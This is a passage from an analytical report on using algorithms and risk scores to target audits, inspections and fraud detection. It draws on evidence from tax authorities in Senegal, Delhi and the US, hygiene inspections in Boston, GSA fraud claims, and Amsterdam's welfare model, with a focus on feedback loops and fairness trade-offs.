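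Some researchers have begun using models to check crime records rather than predict crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) compares areas with others whose crime records have similar patterns, to find places where reporting looks unusual. It cautions that an unusual pattern doesn't show how much crime is missing from the records.

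### What carries over to audits of contracts

Procurement corruption is more like drug dealing than burglary because neither the official nor the favoured firm has a reason to report it. Many cases are found only because an auditor looks, so the feedback loop can start much as it does in the urn model.

Suppose two ministries each sign 1,000 contracts a year, of which 11% are corrupt in the first and 10% in the second. An audit agency checks 200 random contracts in the first ministry and finds 22 corrupt ones, then checks 100 in the second and finds 10. If the agency treats every unaudited contract as clean, corruption seems more than twice as common in the first ministry. If it divided the next year's 300 audits in proportion to these findings, the first ministry would get about 206, and its share would keep growing if the agency repeated this each year.

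An audit agency can avoid this more easily than a police force because an audit that finds nothing still leaves a record, and the agency can train its model only on inspected contracts. In the urn model, a day's patrol that finds nothing leaves no record, so the model can't distinguish a district with little crime from one with few patrols.

That isn't enough if auditors check some contracts more thoroughly than others, as they did with auctions in Chile. A high score could lead an auditor to spend three days on a file that would otherwise have taken one. Semsar and colleagues raise the same concern about police officers, who may be more vigilant inside a predicted area. A procurement agency could at least record how many checks its auditors made on each contract, which is harder to do for a police patrol.

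The problem from Bogotá recurs wherever cases begin with a complaint, as Italian police investigations of contractors typically do. Firms in a town with many competing builders may complain often, while those in a town with one dominant builder may keep quiet because they need its subcontracts. A model trained on the resulting investigations would rate the second town as safer, and reweighting the audits would not correct that.

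Other features of the policing loop apply less well to procurement. Unlike a patrolled neighbourhood, a corrupt supplier can move to a buyer that gets fewer audits, or change the features that attracted attention. Findings in the watched category would then fall, so a procurement loop may stabilise where a policing loop would run away. It would also be slower, because an audit may take months and a conviction years, whereas yesterday's burglary can affect today's patrol map. Neither the Italian nor the Brazilian study retrained its model on audits that the model had selected, so neither estimates how strong the loop would be.

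Censoring depends on when the agency acts. An audit of a finished contract can't undo the corruption in it, so the finding remains a usable label. But a check before the award, as in Paraguay's system, can stop a rigged tender. If the buyer then rewrites the tender and opens it to real competition, the only contract on record will be a clean one. An agency that counted the original flag as a false alarm would train its model to ignore the kind of tender where intervening did the most good.

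## What inspectors and agencies do with algorithmic audit lists

A risk score can help recover money or stop fraud only if someone acts on it. An inspector has to open the case, look hard enough to find what is wrong, and impose a penalty or demand payment. A manager then totals and reports the results. The best evidence on these steps comes from tax offices, but procurement auditors who receive a list of risky contracts face similar choices.

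### Half an audit programme in Senegal

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited. They used rules of thumb, such as skipping firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but no formula. The tax authority then used a risk score to choose about half of the audits, in an experiment that Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe in *How to target enforcement at scale?* The score compared each firm's tax returns with customs data, government payments and reports from trading partners. It rose if, for example, a firm declared less revenue than the treasury had paid it, or if its returns looked odd next to those of similar firms. The economists chose a simple formula that inspectors could understand, and they had too few past audit results to make much use of machine learning.

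The experiment covered two kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can keep requesting information for up to 12 months. Each tax unit chose half of its full audits, and the rest were selected by score. In a desk audit, a single inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. Inspectors chose 45% of these, another 45% were selected by score, and the last 10% were drawn at random.

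In the latest results, audits selected by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those inspectors chose, and they detected 47% less evasion. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the score's audits were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Corruption may have persisted because the same inspectors still carried out the audits, even though they no longer picked all the targets.

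These findings have changed a good deal over time. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer reported that both methods detected a similar amount of evasion, and that audits selected by the score were faster and needed fewer staff.

| Version | Gap in audits carried out | Evasion detected by the score's audits |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 4 points | No significant difference in payments demanded |
| 2024 | Score's audits less likely | Similar amount |
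| September 2025 | 18 points | 89% less |
| January 2026 onwards | 17 points | 47% less |

The figure to use is 47%. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, and World Bank analysts confirmed that the code produces the published results. The package gives no reason for the change from 89%. The instructions for running the code, in the *README* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), date from October 2025, so the authors may have corrected something while preparing for the World Bank's check, but this is a guess.

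The growth of the completion gap since 2022 is easier to understand because the two figures cover different audits. The 4-point gap covered both full and desk audits, while the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, gives the 18-point gap for full audits in its overview of the field, *Intelligent taxation and AI*. Full audits take much more of an inspector's time, and inspectors were more reluctant to start the full audits selected by the score than the desk audits it selected.

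Fewer completed audits probably account for only part of the lost revenue. Suppose inspectors carry out 80 of every 100 audits they choose themselves and 63 of every 100 chosen using the score. If each completed audit yielded the same amount, the score's list would yield 21% less. For the total to be 47% lower, the average yield per completed audit would also have to be about a third lower.

### What the inspectors knew

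Bachas and colleagues attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. In the 2022 version, the firms that inspectors chose had 50% to 80% more revenue on average, so they probably had more tax to evade. Third-party records existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. Among firms with such records, audits chosen by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than audits chosen by inspectors, but among other firms they were less likely to. An inspector may know that a shop with modest declared sales is always full of customers, which no government database records. Better statistics would not have made up for this missing information, since even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

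Expertise explains why inspectors might choose better firms, but it explains less clearly why they did not complete the audits selected by the score. According to Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract, differences between the firms that were visible in the data do not account for this. Inspectors may have judged from experience that a case was hopeless, or they may have preferred cases they had proposed themselves. Their pay and career prospects did not depend on finishing the score's audits. Managers pressed them to put equal effort into both kinds of audit, but the experiment could not legally change their financial incentives.

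In some desk audits, inspectors received a summary of the main risks the score had detected and the third-party data behind it. They were more likely to start these audits but did not find significantly more evasion. Perhaps some inspectors had not been starting audits because they couldn't see why a firm was on the list, or because assembling the data was too much work.

The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the score and how inspectors handled the cases it selected. A tax authority needs to know this combined effect before it adopts such a list. But the experiment can't show how much those cases would have yielded if inspectors had pursued them as hard as the cases they chose themselves. A cursory audit can also wrongly label a firm as honest in the next model's training data.

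### An accurate model in Delhi

A model can pick the right cases and still make little difference. In Delhi, some firms exist only on paper and help real firms evade value added tax (VAT) by reporting sales that never happened. A firm can normally deduct the VAT it has paid to suppliers from the VAT it has collected from customers. A shop that has collected 100,000 rupees in VAT and paid 60,000 owes the government 40,000. With a false invoice for another 30,000 in VAT, it pays only 10,000, and the bogus supplier never pays the government the 30,000. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) cites press estimates that these firms cost Delhi around $300 million a year.

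Tax officials have too few inspectors to visit every suspicious address. *Who's bogus?* (2018) describes a classifier trained on VAT returns to find the firms most likely to be bogus. The labels identified only the bogus firms that officials had already caught, so any other firm could be honest or undiscovered.

*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a field trial in which the researchers used a model to send inspectors to suspicious firms and kept a randomly selected group off the inspection list for comparison. The model accurately identified non-existent firms, both in tests on past data and in the field. But the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations that the tax department cancelled or the amount of tax it recovered.

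This result is informative because it includes a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors visit 100 flagged firms and the department cancels the registrations of 40. If the department also cancels 38 registrations among 100 similar firms that the inspectors did not visit, the visits have added only two cancellations. An agency that counts only the 40 would credit the model with cancellations that would have happened anyway.

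Barwahwala and colleagues attribute the disappointing outcome to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures. Selection bias can easily produce this pattern, because a model trained on firms the department has already caught will be good at finding similar firms, which the department may be about to catch by its usual methods.

The International Growth Centre adds that the model's labels were proxies that did not match what the law lets officials act on. An inspector who finds an empty office has confirmed the prediction, but the department still has to establish a violation before it can cancel the registration, and by then there may be nobody left to collect the tax from. Officials also lacked the time and resources to follow up. The same problem could arise in procurement if a model correctly identified a shell company among the bidders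 but the buyer had no legal ground to exclude it.

### Restaurant inspectors in Boston

Senegalese inspectors who skipped the cases the score selected may have been right to do so. Inspectors in Boston also departed from an algorithm's advice, but with less benefit. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, compared three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect for hygiene. The first was the inspectors' own judgement. The second ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections, which requires only a spreadsheet. The third was a random forest that used more data.

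Both rankings predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did. This was not very surprising. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues report in *Crowdsourcing City Government* that the algorithms entered in an earlier public tournament in Boston were reasonably accurate on inspections that took place after submission.

But better predictions did not lead to better decisions. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, found that inspectors often overrode the rankings, partly to serve other goals of their department. An inspector might reasonably visit a restaurant overdue for a check, or one on the way to the next appointment, before a dirtier one across town. Overall, though, the overrides did not much improve results on those other goals either.

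An evaluation on past data omits this loss because it treats every restaurant at the top of the list as visited. Suppose an inspector finds three violations per visit when choosing restaurants alone and would find four by following the algorithm's ranking. If the inspector follows the ranking on 30% of visits, the average rises only to 3.3. Getting inspectors to follow the existing ranking would then help much more than making the algorithm more accurate.

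Boston is probably not unusual. The researchers eventually interviewed 55 government departments about their own use of such tools. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft based on 29 interviews, reports that many departments had run similar pilots and that all of them left decision-makers considerable discretion.

The Boston and Senegal results differ partly because the tasks do. A restaurant's kitchen looks much the same to each inspector, and Boston had records of earlier visits to learn from. A tax inspector has to find what a firm's accountant has tried to hide, often with little data about the firm. So when staff ignore a list, an agency has to compare what they find with what they would have found by following it, rather than assume that they are being stubborn or that they know better.

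### Property values in Dakar

The results of another experiment with the same Senegalese tax authority strongly favoured algorithms. The authority was registering properties in Dakar for an annual tax based on rental value. Most rentals there are informal, so officials had no reliable price records and valued buildings by their own judgment.

Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, to one of two valuation methods. In half, officials valued properties as before. In the other half, an algorithm predicted values from satellite images and from building features that officials recorded on a tablet. The researchers also calculated the values an algorithm would have predicted from remotely collected data alone. They compared all three sets of values with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289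 properties.

The algorithm that used officials' observations reduced the average error by 45%. The fully remote algorithm, which did not use them, reduced it by 56%. It did better despite fitting the training data less well, because officials had entered some features incorrectly. Officials had also especially undervalued expensive properties. Their valuations gave the top fifth of properties an effective tax rate of 1.7%, compared with 3.8% for the bottom fifth. The fully remote algorithm raised the rate for the top fifth to 6.6%, closer to the 8.6% implied by the tax code.

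Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that the officials who undervalued expensive houses mostly didn't know what the houses were worth. To test whether bribery explained the low valuations, the researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked them to estimate the values. The officials had nothing to gain from a low answer, but they undervalued expensive properties just as they had in the field. Whether they had met the owner also made little difference to their valuations in the field.

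The officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue properties at the bottom of the market. The best policy for accuracy and for protecting poorer owners would therefore be to let officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the algorithm for the rest.

Valuing property differs from choosing whom to audit in several ways. Knebelmann and colleagues stress that they could observe the right value, or at least a professional's estimate of it, for any property they chose. They trained the algorithm on 4,916 such estimates. In the audit experiment, nobody knew how much tax a firm had evaded before an inspector looked, and sometimes the inspection did not establish it either. The people the algorithms replaced also differed in skill. The field officials in Dakar had less training than the assessors, whereas the tax inspectors were highly skilled.

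The algorithm in Dakar also produced the valuation itself, so it did not depend on an inspector being willing to spend months on follow-up. Owners could do little to lower their valuations to save on tax, because the remote algorithm used only a property's location and built area, which are hard to change.

Some procurement tasks, such as estimating what a standard ambulance or a tonne of asphalt should cost, are more like valuing a house. An agency can check these estimates against market prices it collects. Deciding which contracts involved a bribe is much more like choosing tax audits, and the poor results from Senegal are the better guide to it.

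Some figures on using algorithms to choose inspections are more encouraging. According to the International Growth Centre, researchers in Italy found that replacing the least productive 10% of tax audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by 38%. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that earlier studies of algorithms for tax audits mostly used audits that had already taken place. Such estimates assume that inspectors would pursue the algorithm's cases as diligently as their own, but inspectors in Senegal did not.

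### How agencies can game their own measures

Goodhart's law applies to agencies' reports of their own results as much as to contractors' paperwork. Suppose an audit office has 100 weeks of staff time. Simple cases, such as a missing certificate, take a week each, and 80% of them lead to a finding worth $5,000. Complex cases take ten weeks each, and 40% lead to a finding worth $500,000. If the office does only simple cases, it will report 80 findings worth $400,000 in total. If it does only complex ones, it will report four findings worth $2 million. A manager judged on the number of findings or the hit rate would choose the simple cases, and a classifier trained to predict "any finding" would recommend them.

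When a target is based on money, officials can choose the stage at which to count it. The amount in dispute is usually larger than the amount an investigation confirms, which is larger than the amount anyone pays back. An agency under pressure to show results will prefer to report the earliest and largest figure. If it counts flags, it can double its reported results by lowering the threshold for a flag, without doing more inspections.

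Hit rates can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. According to the International Growth Centre, customs inspectors in Paraguay who used a risk algorithm would find fraud in 73% of the shipments they inspected, up from 18%, while doing about 70% fewer full inspections. For every 100 inspections that found 18 cases under the old system, inspectors would do 30 and find about 22. This would catch more fraud and spare honest importers a lot of delay, but the number of frauds caught would rise by only about a fifth, while the hit rate would quadruple. Neither figure measures how many frauds were in the shipments that inspectors didn't open.

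Past hits are also weak evidence of accuracy if the agency chose which ones to present. Any large list will contain some guilty firms, including some that other investigators already know about. A press release about three of them doesn't show how many of the other firms on the list are innocent. Even a complete count of hits needs a comparison group, as the Delhi result shows.

### The $13 billion in suspected fraud

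The most prominent recent figure of this kind comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency. On 25 August 2026, GSA announced that it had uncovered more than $13 billion in suspected fraud by federal contractors since March, and called this the largest suspected fraud bust in its history. The work was part of a White House anti-fraud task force, which GSA said in late May it was joining.

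GSA described the figure's sources only in general terms, as government-wide contracting data, public reporting and enforcement information from inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. The review covered pandemic spending, bid rigging, bribery, false cybersecurity claims and firms' eligibility for contracts, including those under a small-business programme. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that the agency had not explained how it calculated the total or disclosed the number of cases, the contractors involved, or how many it had referred to investigators.

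Without knowing the method, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the $13 billion is an estimate of money lost or the total value of contracts that looked suspicious. These amounts can differ widely. In one case that reporters linked to the announcement, two construction companies used an eligible firm as a front to win contracts reserved for small businesses, including those owned by disabled veterans. They paid the firm a fee of 1% to 3% and did most of the work themselves. The government still got its construction work, so the loss is hard to quantify and probably smaller than the contracts' full value.

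Another large total based on contract values came in November 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security and GSA flagged "$53 billion in federal contracts" in a release listed by Newsroom America. This was the total value of contracts held by more than 1,500 firms that might not have complied with rules on E-Verify, a system for checking that employees may legally work in the country. The firms had 30 days to respond, so the government had not yet established that any had broken the rules, and a breach would not make a whole contract a loss.

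Washington Technology's *GSA claims $13 billion in suspected fraud* (2026) examined the examples that GSA had reportedly given to Breitbart News. The examples, all of which predated the task force, came to about $117 million in alleged fraud, or 0.9% of the $13 billion. The companies had settled for $29 million, or about 0.2%. The construction companies' settlement included $3.7 million for two whistleblowers, which suggests that the case owed more to them than to data analysis.

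Only the construction companies, which agreed to pay $21.3 million, admitted responsibility. The other $7.75 million came from Sierra Nevada Corporation, a defence contractor that had hired a consultant while he was still working for the Defense Department, and that settled without a finding of liability. So the publicly confirmed amount is very small, and none of it came from the review.

Enforcement records were also a source, so the $13 billion may include cases that inspectors general had already opened. If it does, some of the suspicions are bound to prove correct because somebody else had done the investigating. Those cases would not show whether GSA can find new ones.

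The White House has since added GSA's estimate to a public ledger, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA says it’s uncovered ‘record-setting’ $13B in suspected procurement fraud*. *The Fraud Ledger* (White House, 2026) reports three kinds of result separately. "Fraud uncovered" is an estimate from data analysis, "fraud stopped" is the annual saving from measures such as suspensions and rule changes, and "fraud enforced" is money recovered through indictments, settlements and penalties. Agencies supply all three figures themselves, and the definition of "stopped" does not require proof of fraud, so an agency could record a saving from suspending an innocent supplier.

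Official tallies of this sort have needed correction before. In August 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the savings claimed by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Its report, *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), found that DOGE's public list overstated savings from cancelled property leases by more than $80 million and gave too little information about how savings on contracts were calculated.

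GSA has since released more figures, including $1.2 billion in suspected fraud in Covid contracts, which Robles (2026) covered in September in *GSA claims it found $1.2B in suspected COVID-related contracting fraud*. The small confirmed amount doesn't show that the suspicions are wrong, because such cases can take years. Prosecutors indicted the Sierra Nevada consultant in 2024, and the company settled only in July 2026. Fraud that GSA first spotted this spring could easily take until 2028 to settle, long after the agency has used the $13 billion as an annual result.

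## Unequal flagging and the harm of acting on a wrong flag

A wrong flag wastes some of an agency's work, but the person or firm flagged can lose a tax refund, a benefit or a contract, often for months before anyone corrects the mistake. Detectors also flag some groups far more often than others, even when the system has no data on group membership. The most detailed evidence on this comes from American tax audits.

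### Race and tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect data on race, so it can't use race to choose audits. But Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They used data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,000 audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014, which the IRS had checked almost line by line.

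The researchers had to estimate race too. They used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to calculate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method gives a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black a weight of 0.7 in the Black audit rate and 0.3 in the non-Black rate. It produces audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This estimate is too low if, among people with the same estimated probability, those who are Black are audited more often.

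The other method fits a straight line through the audit rates at each probability and compares its two ends, which gives a gap of 1.34 points. This estimate is too high if the names and neighbourhoods that suggest a taxpayer is Black are also linked to audits for other reasons, such as low income. The researchers found that both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, where voter records include race, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

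Much of the gap involves the earned income tax credit (EITC), which the government pays to workers on low and middle incomes, with more for those who have children. The IRS audited about 1.45% of people who claimed it and 0.31% of those who didn't, and Black taxpayers claim it more often. Their higher claim rate accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. By the study's main calculation, about 70% comes from unequal audit rates between Black claimants and other claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), a summary of an earlier draft of the study, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of EITC audits.

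The IRS conducts nearly all of these audits by post, and in about two-thirds of them it holds back the refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, it normally rejects the claim. Elzayn and colleagues point out that people who don't reply may still be entitled to the credit, and that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. If an agency recorded every unanswered letter as a confirmed overclaim and trained a model on the results, the model would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters.

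### How the choice of target produced the gap

Among claimants who had underpaid their tax by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often, so larger underpayments don't explain the disparity.

A better explanation is that the IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claims looked for overclaimed credits, such as those claimed for a child who lived elsewhere, and not for unpaid tax in general. Suppose a self-employed builder earns $90,000 but declares $15,000 and claims the EITC. An audit of the credit can recover a few thousand dollars at most. A wider audit could also recover the tax on the other $75,000, but a model that predicts only overclaimed credits does not count that tax.

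To test this explanation, Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited EITC returns as a population whose true errors they knew. They then simulated auditing 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate, using different targets. Two of the simulations used a random forest's predictions, and two assumed that the agency already knew the true errors.

| Claimants chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
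|---|---|---|
| IRS practice for 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap because the two groups tend to make different errors. By one estimate, 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns listed a child who did not qualify. The rules may contribute, since an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child even when helping to support that child. The largest amounts of hidden business income were more common among non-Black claimants. Because the credit has a maximum and the amount of income someone can hide does not, the largest underpayments come mostly from hidden income.

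Poor predictions probably widened the gap as well. If the IRS had audited the taxpayers who overclaimed the most, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points, but it was almost 2. The birth records the IRS uses to check claims lacked the father's details more often when the taxpayer was Black, so a father who lives with his child can appear unrelated to the child. Among the groups that Stanford HAI lists, single men with dependants had the highest audit rates, at 7.7% for Black men and 3.5% for other men.

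The IRS keeps its selection formula confidential, so the role of the target is an inference. The inference is fairly strong because the programme's stated aim in official documents is to find ineligible claims, and the simulation with that aim came close to the real audit rates.

If the IRS instead pursued total unpaid tax, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of its EITC audits. Auditing such a return cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the average audit would cost about ten times as much. The average underpayment on the selected returns would rise from about $6,000 to $10,200, which would more than cover the extra cost. These underpayment figures come from the intensive random audits, though, and an ordinary audit might find less. Elzayn and colleagues expect that the IRS would have to do fewer EITC audits at first, because it has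 a limited number of staff who can examine business accounts.

Overclaimed credits were a poor measure of unpaid tax, and selecting taxpayers by that measure caused harm without any gaming on their part. Some politicians care more about money paid out wrongly than about tax never collected, and for them the old target was the right one. Someone had to choose between the two targets, and that choice determined who received the letters.

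### What the IRS has done since

In May 2023 Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. That autumn he announced that it would substantially reduce postal audits of refundable credits. The agency's main division for these cases started 183,607 EITC audits in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax.

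The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and filled in many of the missing parental records, although fathers' details are still missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants. It planned to pilot two machine-learning models, one to look for ineligible credit claims of all kinds and the other to examine business expenses on returns that claim the credits.

Reducing audits means fewer people are wrongly audited, but it doesn't by itself narrow the gap between groups. If the IRS halved its audits of every group, it would still audit Black claimants at about three times the rate of others. In September 2024 an advisory group wrote in the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* that it could not tell from the available data whether the changes would work. Eight months later TIGTA found that the IRS still had no results and no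 target for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of the people it audits every year.

Since then the IRS has lost thousands of staff. It opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in the previous year, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The remaining audits fall mostly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, according to *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026), published in September. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026), published the same month, describes a review that found the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some.

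The IRS is also under pressure to return to its old target. Republicans have pushed it to reduce wrongly paid credits, while Democrats have pushed it to audit fewer poor people, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* (2024). Cohn's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (2026) reports that the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The rise may be unrelated to the cut in audits, but it gives Republicans an argument for the old target.

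### Why fairness measures conflict

Most people would want to reduce the large gap in the IRS case. Deciding whether a detector is fair is often harder, because reasonable measures of fairness can contradict one another.

Suppose a procurement agency uses a classifier to score 1,000 builders and 1,000 caterers. Of these, 200 builders and 100 caterers are offenders. The classifier has 50% sensitivity and 50% precision in both groups.

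| | Builders | Caterers |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 200 | 100 |
| Innocent suppliers | 800 | 900 |
| Offenders flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Innocent suppliers flagged | 100 | 50 |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 5.6% |

An inspector could call this fair, since a flag is equally likely to be right in either group and offenders in both are equally likely to get caught. But honest builders are more than twice as likely as honest caterers to get flagged, so they could call it unfair.

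Better programming can't remove this conflict. If r is the share of offenders in a group, then

false-positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). When r differs between two groups, an imperfect classifier that catches anyone can't have the same precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate in both.

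The agency could reduce the builders' false-positive rate to 5.6% by flagging fewer builders. At the same precision, it would flag 89 builders instead of 200 and catch 44 offenders instead of 100. It could also equalise the rates by wrongly flagging about 62 more honest caterers, but this would not help the builders.

The most important measure depends on what happens after a flag. If an inspector only reads a file, precision is a sensible priority. If flagged suppliers lose contracts, the false-positive rate matters more because it is an honest supplier's risk of losing work.

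The calculation also assumes that the agency knows how many offenders are in each group. But if auditors had looked harder at builders, past records would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair detector

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to deal with these problems before using a model on real people. Its system, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications for investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on the city's confidential data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project's history.

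The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but the direction of the difference depended on the measure.

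| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, and because of this difference the measures were bound to conflict. The city decided to equalise the two groups' chances of being flagged when there was nothing to investigate, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

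The developers did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link between the label and features associated with nationality. On the test data, the reweighting removed most of the gap, and the model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

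The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

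The extra investigations happened because the threshold suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have solved this.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, women would have been 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Two groups with the same underlying risk would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five. The published accounts don't include a test of whether chance could explain the difference.

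The project's own incentives may also have contributed. The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if it stayed biased, so the bias test became a target. The developers adjusted the weights until the model passed on the data they had, but that was weak evidence that it would treat new applicants fairly. The reweighting also left other gaps open and widened one of them, the higher rate of wrong flags for parents.

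Hilde Weerts, a researcher in Eindhoven, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really be established only after it has occurred. This supports running small pilots like Amsterdam's, which exposed the problem before the model had scored tens of thousands of people. But in March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had considered the whole experiment disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

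Bias remained after the pilot ended because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose wrong flags had fallen more often on women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The city learned this only because it had tested the caseworkers to compare them with the model, and agencies rarely do that.

### People who can't afford to game

Amsterdam's applicants had little chance to adapt to Smart Check. When people have time to adapt, some find it easier than others, which can make a classifier unfair even if it treats people with the same features the same way.

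*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which one group finds it harder than another to change its features. Suppose suppliers get a compliance score from 0 to 100, and those who would score at least 50 without manipulation deserve to pass. A large firm with a legal department can afford to add up to 10 points by polishing its paperwork. A small firm pays twice as much per point, so it can afford only five.

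The agency could pass exactly the firms that deserved it by setting the pass mark at 60 if every firm were large, or at 55 if every firm were small. With both kinds of firm, every pass mark produces errors. At 57, large firms with real scores of 47 to 49 wrongly pass, and small firms with real scores of 50 and 51 wrongly fail. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model generally, the agency's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the group with low costs and wrongly rejects some members of the other.

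Subsidising the weaker group can harm it, because the agency may respond by raising the pass mark. If a subsidy halved the small firms' costs, the agency could move the mark to 60 and classify every firm correctly. A small firm with a real score of 58, which used to pass without doing anything, would then have to pay for two more points. Hu and colleagues find cases in which a subsidy leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the agency.

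*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the social burden as what people who deserve to pass must spend to do so. In the example, a pass mark of 50 imposes no burden. At 57, a firm with a real score of 50 needs seven more points, which cost a small firm twice as much as a large one. Milli and colleagues prove that the burden rises whenever an agency gains accuracy by becoming stricter to counter gaming. It can also rise faster for the group that was already worse off, which they illustrate with American credit scores and simulated behaviour.

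In procurement, large contractors probably find it easier than small ones to learn what triggers a flag, because they bid more often and employ people to study the results. But nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### Small, new and local suppliers

Small suppliers might also attract more wrong flags for reasons unrelated to gaming. Many features summarize a firm's record, and a short record is a less reliable guide to how the firm behaves. Suppose a detector flags any firm that was the only bidder for at least half of the contracts it won, and that honest firms are the only bidder for 30% of the contracts they win. An honest new firm with two contracts has a 51% chance of being flagged, compared with 5% for an honest established firm with 20.

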